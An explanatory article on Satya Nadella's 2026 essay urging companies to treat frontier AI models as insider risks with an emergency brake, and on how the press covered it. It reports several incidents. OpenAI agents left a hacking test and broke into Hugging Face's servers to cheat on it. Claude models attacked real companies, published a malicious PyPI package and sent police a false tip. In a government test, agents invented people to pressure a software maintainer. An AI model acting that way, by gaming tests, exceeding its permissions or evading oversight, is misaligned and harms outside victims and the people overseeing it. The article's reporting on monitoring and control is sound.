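# Satya Nadella's October 2026 call for an AI emergency brake: the incidents behind it and how the press received it

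## What Satya Nadella proposed on 10 October 2026

On Saturday 10 October 2026, Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay about how companies should run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He advised them to treat the most capable models, known as frontier models, as insider risks. An insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access to a company's systems will make a mistake, turn malicious or come under an attacker's control. Nadella also wanted companies to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, which he compared to having an emergency brake. Many headline writers used the comparison.

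The essay followed months of disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had misused or broken into outside systems. German reports stressed the fear of losing control over AI, Indian ones treated the essay as security advice for companies, and Russian ones took it as a call to brake AI development. Critics thought Nadella had mostly described existing practices in new words.

The text itself, Nadella's *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), is only about 800 words long. He posted it on the social network X and on his personal blog. ("Super intelligence" is the name that President Trump wants people to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

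### Nadella and Microsoft's stake in AI

Nadella has run Microsoft since 2014. The company first invested in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and later built many of its products on OpenAI's models. GeekWire reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft put it into its office assistant, its programming assistant and the cloud service that other companies use to build on such models.

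In November 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic, and Anthropic pledged to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, according to Quartz. In 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork, a workplace product built around Anthropic's technology. It also trains its own models, of which SmarterX counted seven. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in Nadella's advice, because it invests in AI developers, develops AI itself, and sells AI to the companies he was advising.

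He had been addressing those companies for months. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, he warned businesses that they were paying for AI twice. Several executives and investors were worried at the time that developers were gaining too much access to their customers' data. That month Quartz also quoted his complaint to a meeting of engineers that two companies could not own all the "token capital" while everybody else rented it. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reported that in September he called for human control over advanced AI, broader access to it and more control for the businesses that use it. His advice in October was the same, but he now based it on security rather than on the money and know-how he had cited in July.

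### The argument

For example, a medical supplies wholesaler might set up an agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself using other software. The agent would watch the stock, write to manufacturers and place orders.

Nadella starts from ordinary software. If an old-fashioned stock program orders the same gloves twice, a programmer can trace the fault to a particular path through the code and repair it. Nobody can do this with a frontier model. A developer does not write such a model line by line. It trains the model on huge amounts of data, and the training sets billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine what the model does. When the agent orders the gloves twice, no engineer can point to the training text or the group of weights responsible. (Researchers can trace some behaviours part of the way, but with nothing like a programmer's reliability.)

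Companies nevertheless give these models their most sensitive data and let them take actions the business depends on. Nadella thinks the company that deploys a model remains responsible for those actions. If a wholesaler's agent sends a hospital the wrong drug, the developer's promise that the model is safe does not excuse the wholesaler. More generally, he sees a need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

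Nadella then calls alignment, the attempt to make a model's aims match what people intend, a hard problem and moves on to engineering. This is sensible, because the rest of his argument works whether or not anyone ever solves alignment. He does not assume that models are malicious, only that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Companies have decades of practice with such actors. They establish who the person is, grant only the access the job needs, keep a record of activity and set boundaries. The comparison with staff is stronger than it may look, because employers also manage people without being able to trace their decisions to particular brain cells.

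Two easier answers fail, in his view. One is to read the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and Nadella makes access to it "non-negotiable". He rejects "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in internal numbers which people cannot read, as an excuse for secrecy. But the written working may not match what actually produced the answer, so a company cannot rely on it. (A deployer cannot enforce this demand alone. Only the developer can build a model whose reasoning is open to view, which makes it an exception in an essay otherwise aimed mostly at deployers.)

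Nadella recommends having AI models monitor other models, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model inside an opaque layer of software and another opaque model monitoring it.

That leaves controls outside the model. Nadella cites a principle of information security from the 1970s: a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. In the wholesaler's case, software called a harness runs the agent's work step by step, and a separate list fixes which actions the agent can take. The agent can propose an order for a million syringes, but the order goes out only if it passes a check that the agent cannot bypass or alter.

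### The seven principles

Nadella closes with seven rules that he calls "principles of observability", although they also cover access rights and shutdown.

Model diversity comes first. A company should not depend on a single model for any important outcome, and no model should verify its own work. The wholesaler might use another developer's model to check every order above a certain size. If the agent has changed an order for 400 boxes to 4,000, the second model has a fair chance of catching the error, though two models trained on much the same text can miss the same errors.

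Under "Observe everything", he wants each meaningful action to leave evidence that people can read and nobody can secretly alter. For the wholesaler, this means logging all messages and orders where the agent can't change them. Staff should be able to reconstruct how a result came about without relying on the model's own explanations.

Nadella uses "verifiability" to mean constant testing of the whole system, including how it handles failures, attacks, unusual cases and changes. The wholesaler would send its agent a forged email, supposedly from a manufacturer, asking for a new delivery address. It would also cut the link to the warehouse halfway through an order, and it would repeat both tests after every software update. Testing the model alone would miss many problems, since they may come from how the model and the surrounding software work together.

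The fourth rule, independent controls, lets the deployer decide what a model can access and do. The wholesaler lets the agent see stock levels, keeps it out of the staff records and sets a daily spending limit. The wholesaler should not need the developer's permission for any of this.

Independent auditability overlaps with the rules on model diversity and on records, and Nadella could probably have merged them. It adds that no single model should control both what a system does and the evidence people use to judge whether it did what they intended. So the wholesaler's auditor compares the orders with delivery notes from the manufacturers and ignores the agent's weekly summary of its own work.

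The emergency brake is part of the sixth rule, containment. Nadella wrote that companies should treat every model as already compromised and limit it from the beginning, and that an authorised person must be able to halt a model at any point in its work, either for a while or for good. The rule combines two safeguards. Limits on what the agent can reach work from the start, even when nobody is watching, while a brake helps only after somebody notices a problem. The wholesaler needs both an account that gives the agent access only to the ordering system and a shift manager who can halt the agent after the sixtieth of two hundred bad orders. Those sixty orders will still have gone out, and Nadella does not discuss how to reverse what a stopped model has already done. He expects more advanced models to need more advanced containment, with industry-agreed standards for the technology.

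Under this definition, the brake acts on a model running in one company's systems. The developer can keep training the model's successor, and other customers can keep using the same model. The brake can also pause the work and let it resume later.

The last of the seven rules is incident disclosure. When a system fails or an attacker takes it over, the company should promptly tell the people affected, and the industry should have a way to share what went wrong, which controls failed and how to prevent a repeat. The wholesaler would call the hospitals that received the wrong stock and then explain the failure to other firms. Nadella wants the explanation to cover details of the set-up that change how an agent behaves while it runs, such as the standing instructions the wholesaler gave its agent. This rule probably depends most on companies' goodwill, since an honest report may embarrass the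 firm that makes it and mainly help its competitors.

### What Nadella did not ask for

Nadella's essay does not call for developers to stop or slow the training of new models. When he mentions containment for more advanced models, he assumes that developers will build them. He does not propose a law, a regulator or a licence. He wants industry standards where existing rules fall short, but does not say who should write them.

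The omission is notable because a public argument over slowing AI development was already under way. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reports that Nadella had joined the argument a month earlier by supporting AI evaluators, the people who test models for dangers. His October essay does not mention evaluators, though it makes a general demand for independent audits.

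Nadella also names no developer or incident, although *MS CEO "AI 언제든 멈출 수 있어야"⋯비상 장치 강조* (정, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed further misbehaviour by its model Claude the day before. He makes no promise on Microsoft's behalf and gives no date by which its own products will meet the seven rules. The essay leaves several practical matters open, such as who counts as an authorised person and how soon a disclosure must come to be "timely".

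### The replies and the wire copy

Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Mustafa Suleyman and Elon Musk responded to the post.

Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 and leads Microsoft AI under Nadella, has publicly gone further than Nadella's essay on when to stop AI development. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised to halt Microsoft's work on a superintelligent system if it threatened people. By December 2026 he was urging companies in general to stop developing models that they cannot align or control, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). He treats alignment, which Nadella had set aside, as a condition of building a model at all.

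Musk is Microsoft's competitor, business partner and former opponent in court. His company xAI made Grok, a rival to ChatGPT, and he sued Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024, but in May 2025 he agreed to let Microsoft host Grok on Azure, Fortune (2025) reported. He had replied to Nadella on X before. When Nadella announced that GPT-5 had arrived in Microsoft's products, Musk wrote that OpenAI would "eat Microsoft alive", according to GeekWire.

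Much of the press coverage was wire copy, which a news agency writes once and many outlets print with few or no changes. A dozen articles may therefore repeat one reporter's reading of the essay, so their number is poor evidence of how many journalists shared that reading.

Webindia123 and Times of Oman both ran reports headlined *Most trustworthy AI system demands least inherent model trust* (2026). Free Press Journal published reports from two agencies, which can make one newspaper look like two separate sources. The Indian agency ANI supplied the text of *'Trust The Model The Least'*, and another agency, IANS, supplied *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*. In the headline of the IANS report, Nadella urges companies to build "kill switches", a term he never used.

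Reports from separate agencies were not always independent. The IANS report, which Prokerala ran on 11 October as *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026), shares several phrases with the Bloomberg text used in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). Both describe models as "potential insider threats", and both give the same example of a recent incident, a false tip to the police in a homicide case.

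## The AI hacking incidents that preceded the proposal

The false tip to the police was one of the milder incidents behind the coverage. In the most serious cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack, and the models attacked real organisations that had no part in the tests.

News reports often mentioned all these cases together. Some were hacking in the ordinary sense, because a model got into a system without permission, but in others a model misused a website open to everyone.

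| Date in 2026 | What happened | Break-in? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A Claude model got into an outside organisation's system | Yes | Test |
| From April | Three Claude models got into the systems of three more organisations | Yes | Tests |
| 11–12 July | OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's servers | Yes | Test |
| 18 July | Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | No | Test |
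| By 20 July | An OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub | No sign of one | Inside OpenAI |
| 25–28 July | Claude and OpenAI agents targeted outsiders during a British government test | Attempted | Test |
| By 9 October | Claude ran commands on a server, submitted forms and reached restricted data | In some cases | Tests and internal use |
| By 11 October | An OpenAI system uploaded users' images to online platforms | No | Unclear |

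### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The German news agency dpa reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI-Sorgen* that an AI made by OpenAI had left a secured test environment and hacked into computers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It called the case the most sensational so far. The report is accurate, except that the "AI" was a large number of agents running on several OpenAI models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

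OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only practice targets. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task requires an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet.

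Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 before the incident, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer account that the company published on 26 August. Agents stuck on these tasks started to look for the answers elsewhere, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them.

The agents spent days attacking Hugging Face to cheat on the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. Most of them had already worked out the right answer from material online. They had also read that the test checked how an agent found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

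The trouble had begun in May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with the server's problems in July did not know its extent. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

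They were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and a day later they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers. From 13 July they targeted OpenAI's own network, where they eventually took full control of a research cluster. OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert on 19 July, linked it to the breach at Hugging Face on 20 July, and disclosed it publicly the next day.

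Hugging Face had by then published its own account, on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, so the account is a useful check on OpenAI's. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents over a weekend, which fits OpenAI's dates, since 11 and 12 July were a Saturday and a Sunday. The company's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data.

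OpenAI's August account describes a more serious breach than Hugging Face's does. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. The two accounts do not really conflict, because Hugging Face applied the word "limited" to the data, not to the control the agents had gained.

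The agents also got into an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used without permission. They only read from two of the accounts, but stored data in one and routed traffic through another. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour changed over the summer. In July it described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In August it reported, more worryingly, that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group went ahead. Others declined to take part, and one of them wrote: "clearly unethical. We won't."

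Outsiders have checked parts of this account. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI establish what the agents had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced models, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Hugging Face can confirm what happened on its servers, but it could not see what the agents wrote to themselves, so the public depends on OpenAI and the investigators it gave access to for an explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

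#### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a model of this kind ready before an attack.

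OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, paused part of the training of its newest models and, as of late August, had its largest planned training run on hold. It also restricted internet access for research work and began requiring automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

One of the new rules resembles Nadella's emergency brake. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI published this six weeks before Nadella's essay, and it applies to the company's own research, not to a customer's office.

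OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its ability to spot such behaviour. In the same kind of test, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what a ChatGPT customer should expect, though agents that a company builds itself may not have the same protections.

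### Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared on Friday 9 October, the day before Nadella's essay. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It reached data that the owner had restricted to people with an access token or to those who paid.
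- It got round limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Anthropic's count of four refers to categories, not individual incidents. Only the first category is plainly hacking. The third comes close, because the model took data without the permission or payment the owner required. The second involved submitting a form, which is not a break-in, and the limits in the fourth were on Claude's own tool.

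In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic described the real-world impact as "minimal" and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the cases, though the police confirmed the false tip.

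#### The false tip

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in and submitted the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide.

*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the model's tip as saying "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms. A person would probably have seen that a made-up witness statement in a murder case counts as destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

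The police confirmed the main facts in a statement to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They first learned of the tip when Anthropic contacted them on Wednesday 7 October. They found it among the spam in the website's records, and nobody had passed it on to investigators.

They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the fake tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The gap was actually nearly twelve weeks, though Anthropic was also unaware of the tip for most of that time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police nine days later. Anthropic's main failure was therefore taking ten weeks to notice what its model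 had done.

The tip did little harm because it went to spam, so "minimal" is a fair description of the outcome, but Anthropic can take no credit for it.

#### Tests, internal use and the internet cut-off

The false tip came from a test, but other cases came from Anthropic's internal use of its own model, which is closer to ordinary business use than a hacking test is. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also mentioned both tests and internal use. The tasks were ordinary too, and included web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but accepted that people give models vague tasks every day.

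Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". 정 described this as a tightening of restrictions, which understates the change. But the cut-off covers only evaluations, and some of the problems arose outside them. Anthropic is also changing how it trains Claude, to make such behaviour less likely.

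### Anthropic's four earlier break-ins

Bloomberg's report on Nadella's essay, carried by Deccan Chronicle, mentioned several hacks as well as the false tip, and the IANS report on Prokerala referred to "multiple hacks involving third-party websites". Apart from the Hugging Face incident, the most likely candidates for these hacks are four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July and 9 September.

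Anthropic found the first three incidents after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted it to search the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results. In each case Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve secret information. Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

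The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target's name matched a real company's web address, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic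 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described this belief as "a false premise it defended against contrary evidence".

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring because the model was the newest of the three, but warned that three isolated cases cannot establish a trend.

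The fourth case was older than the others. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's system during a test from the same supplier. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, while it was assembling records for METR, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. (Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records that the first pass had flagged, so the result depends partly on one Claude model's ability to recognise misconduct by another.)

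In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar had pressed Anthropic on whether the first three incidents were the only ones (they were not) and how close a model had come to obtaining money. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 tried to raise money for a phone number so it could register an account, and that every attempt failed.

Public knowledge of these four cases comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which did not name the victims. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic planned a review by METR as an outside check.

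Anthropic's view of the cases also shifted. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information about where they were. This argument has some merit, since a model that believes a target is fictional has not obviously disobeyed anyone by attacking it. It is weakest for Opus 4.7, which continued the attack after identifying the target as real. By September Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

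Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It promised continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its suppliers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 31 August, adds real-time blocking and alerts. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in the July cases.

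### The British government's test

Bloomberg attributed the incidents it mentioned to disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it was probably not referring to this one. But this incident involved the same models, and the account of it comes from a public body instead of a developer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, which is too small a gap to account for the difference.

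In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the incidents, but it thought several had come close to causing it, because alert people had stopped the agents and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these had not left their test environment. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour. GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this took place, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

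AISI has since decided that its testers must justify internet access each time they want it. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

### OpenAI's GitHub post and the users' images

OpenAI disclosed another case on 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused an unreleased model after the model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios treated this as a separate incident, while Fortune (2026) reported that the same model had broken into Hugging Face. Both may be right, since one model could have been involved in two incidents. The model exceeded the limits OpenAI had set for it, but posting on a public site is not hacking.

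In September OpenAI published six more reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, the Associated Press noted in its article on the false tip.

The German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung listed a dpa story headlined "KI von OpenAI lud Nutzer-Bilder zu Online-Plattformen hoch" ("OpenAI's AI uploaded users' images to online platforms") beside its article on Nadella. Going by the headline, this was a privacy failure rather than a hack, because the system uploaded images it already had. Since the images belonged to users, the uploads may have affected ordinary customers, which none of the hacking tests did directly. But the headline alone does not establish whether the uploads happened in a test or in a product people were using.

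## German coverage and the fear of losing control

Much of the German coverage of Nadella's essay came from a single article that the news agency dpa issued on Sunday 11 October, the day after the essay appeared. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Microsoft-Chef will „Notbremse“ in Künstlicher Intelligenz* reproduces it in full. The agency connected the essay with public alarm over AI hacking, which Nadella had not mentioned.

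### The dpa report

The text opens with "Nach Aufregung über Hacking-Attacken durch KI" ("After uproar over hacking attacks by AI"). According to dpa, Nadella was proposing rules for the technology, and the measures revealed how worried he was. Most readers will take "after" to mean "because of", although it need only mean "later than".

In the next sentence, dpa wrote that Nadella had called for a kind of emergency brake "aus Sorge vor einem Kontrollverlust" (out of worry about a loss of control). dpa gave no source for this motive. It then explained that a human must always be able to stop a model or switch it off in the middle of a task.

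Nadella's own phrase was "an authorized person", meaning someone like the wholesaler's shift manager, whom the company has given the right to halt an agent. In dpa's version, any human could halt it, and the contrast is between people and machines.

dpa wrote that hacking attacks AI software carried out by itself during tests had fuelled fears about the technology, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as the most sensational example. It reported that some industry insiders said afterwards that nobody could entirely rule out AI getting out of control and destroying humanity. dpa did not name these insiders, and their claim is weaker than it sounds, since very little can be ruled out entirely. The agency added that such extreme warnings are controversial.

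None of this is false, and dpa never claimed that Nadella expected human extinction. But by the sixth sentence after the opening, its report has moved from a stop button for a company's software to the end of humanity. A reader could easily suppose that Nadella had extinction in mind when he proposed the button, but he had set aside the problem of alignment, where most arguments about extinction begin.

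The rest of the dpa report stays closer to the essay. It says that people must be able to follow everything a model does, that no model may control the data people use to judge it, and that everyone should assume from the start that a model is "kompromittiert" (compromised). dpa put "kompromittiert" in quotation marks but did not explain that in computer security it usually means an attacker has gained control. It also translated Nadella's line about observing models with "überwachen", which can mean either technical monitoring or police surveillance. Both choices are defensible, but they make the essay sound more like a plan for guarding a dangerous prisoner.

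dpa covered three of the seven rules: those on records, independent audits and containment. It left out the comparison with insider risks, which is in the essay's title, and the argument that a company remains responsible for what its models do. Without them, German readers had little reason to think that Nadella was mainly addressing companies that use AI. dpa also left out the rule on disclosing incidents, an odd omission because this rule would have supported its own reading better than anything it quoted.

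The agency was writing for a different audience from Nadella's. Few readers of a regional newspaper run AI agents, but many had been following the incidents, and for them Nadella's essay was another development in a continuing story. Beside the article, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung listed other dpa stories about Claude's false tip to the police, American AI executives who wanted slower development, and OpenAI's dismissal of three employees after revelations about AI.

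### How the text travelled

The Rhein-Zeitung's *Microsoft-Chef will «Notbremse» in Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) has the same headline and opening as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's version. Both were published at 13:06, which suggests that the newspapers' websites imported the agency's text automatically.

At 14:54 the financial news service dpa-AFX issued a version for investors. BÖRSE ONLINE, the website of a German stock-market magazine, ran it above figures on Microsoft's shares, and the portal FinanzNachrichten carried it as *Microsoft-Chef will 'Notbremse' in Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). This version opens with a dateline from Redmond, Microsoft's home town, followed by the worry about losing control. It omits dpa's opening about the uproar and the remark that the measures revealed how worried Nadella was. The remaining paragraphs match dpa's.

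The Austrian news agency APA dropped the same opening, removed the sub-headings and published the text under its own name. News.at's *Microsoft-Chef will "Notbremse" in Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) mentions dpa only in the photo credit. An Austrian who also read the story in a German newspaper might well have thought that two agencies had independently reached the same view of the essay.

A grammatical error shows how little anyone edited the text. In the sentence about human extinction, dpa wrote "gerate" where German requires "geratene", and the BÖRSE ONLINE and News.at versions repeat the error.

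The cuts changed the argument slightly. The two newspapers open with the hacking attacks and present Nadella's rules as a response to them. The financial and Austrian versions mention the attacks in the second paragraph, as background. All the complete versions still give the worry about losing control as his motive, so the shorter texts weaken dpa's reading without removing it.

### ntv and the warnings from within the industry

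The German news channel ntv focused more on who was speaking. The headline of its article, *Microsoft-Boss sorgt sich vor KI-Kontrollverlust* (2026), mentions the loss of control, but the summary does not mention hacking. The summary begins with "ausgerechnet" (roughly "of all people") and reports that the leading developers of AI models, and those who profit from the models, were warning about the risks and that Nadella had now joined them.

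ntv quoted Nadella's line about observation in exactly dpa's German, and the sentence is clumsy enough that two translators would hardly have produced it separately. ntv therefore probably worked at least partly from dpa's text, and its headline is weak support for dpa's account of the motive.

The irony is fair up to a point, but Nadella's advice mostly suits Microsoft's interest, so it deserves less weight than a warning against that interest would. He told companies not to depend on a single model, but he did not tell anyone to buy less AI. Microsoft already lets business customers of its Copilot assistant choose between OpenAI's models and Claude, as Windows Latest (2026) noted in August, when Nadella also warned against depending on a single model.

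Danish coverage was similar. *AI-chef i opråb* (Jæger, 2026) reported that the heads of AI companies had been issuing warnings for a month and that Nadella was the latest to do so. According to the caption under his photograph in the Danish tabloid B.T., he wants to make a brake that can stop AI if it runs wild. This goes further than dpa did. Nadella did not offer to build anything, and his brake stops one model at work in one company, not AI as a whole.

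### Dr. Web and "Entfesselte Superintelligenz"

Dobler's *Nadella* (2026) took a different approach from dpa's report. It appeared in Dr. Web, an online magazine for people who run websites and businesses, and its full headline translates as "The emergency brake for AI models belongs in the operators' hands". Dr. Web published it in the cybersecurity section at 06:13 on 11 October, almost seven hours before dpa's report, so Dobler cannot have relied on the agency.

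Nadella did not write that sentence, but it is a good summary of his rules on containment and independent controls. Together, those rules give the brake to the company that runs the model, not to its developer or a government. dpa told its readers that "a human" should hold the brake, but not which organization that person should work for. Dobler also promised to explain what Nadella wanted from companies and what the EU already required of them, topics far removed from human extinction.

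FinanzNachrichten also ran a report headlined *Entfesselte Superintelligenz* (2026), "Unleashed superintelligence". Readers unaware of President Trump's campaign to rename AI would expect news that a machine smarter than people had broken loose. The summary underneath is much calmer. It says that Nadella had set out clear principles for the safe use of powerful models and had already warned several times about the risks of the "KI-Hype" (AI hype).

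The word "hype" fits badly with a headline about an unleashed superintelligence, because people who complain of hype usually think AI can do less than its sellers promise. The writer may have meant the AI boom. The summary is right, though, that Nadella had issued warnings before, which matters for dpa's account of his motives.

### Whether the incidents prompted the essay

The best argument for dpa's reading is that Nadella's reasons for wanting customers to have more control shifted from money and know-how in July to security in October. Most of the disclosures about AI hacking came in between. It would be strange if none of them had influenced Nadella, whose company works closely with both developers.

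The dates also fit. Anthropic published its latest disclosure on Friday 9 October, and the copy of the essay on Nadella's blog is time-stamped 7:40 on Saturday morning, Pacific time, so a practised writer could have produced the 800 words overnight. But the timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face had published something about such incidents in every month since July. An essay posted on almost any day that autumn would have appeared soon after one of these publications.

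Nadella also writes of models that are "compromised" and of the need to "contain" them. In his rule on disclosure, he writes "when", not "if", systems fail, and he wants companies to share "what went wrong, which controls failed". That is close to a description of the reports OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing, and this passage reads more like a response to the events of the summer than anything else in the essay.

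His talk of compromised models is weaker evidence, because it doesn't fit the incidents well. Nadella's stated concern is that a capable actor "can make mistakes or be compromised", which is how a security department talks about staff. But no outsider had taken control of OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, or of Claude when it sent the false tip. The models did these things while carrying out their own tasks. An essay written mainly in response to the incidents might have said more about models that exceed their instructions unprompted.

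Nadella attributes his call to companies' reliance on models whose behaviour they cannot trace, not to the hacking. "That's why it's time to step back," he writes, and assess how far companies can trust these systems. dpa reported the substance of this, but near the end and as a difference between AI and older software, not as his reason for writing. The essay names no incident, never uses the phrase "loss of control" and mentions attacks only once, in a list of things companies should test for.

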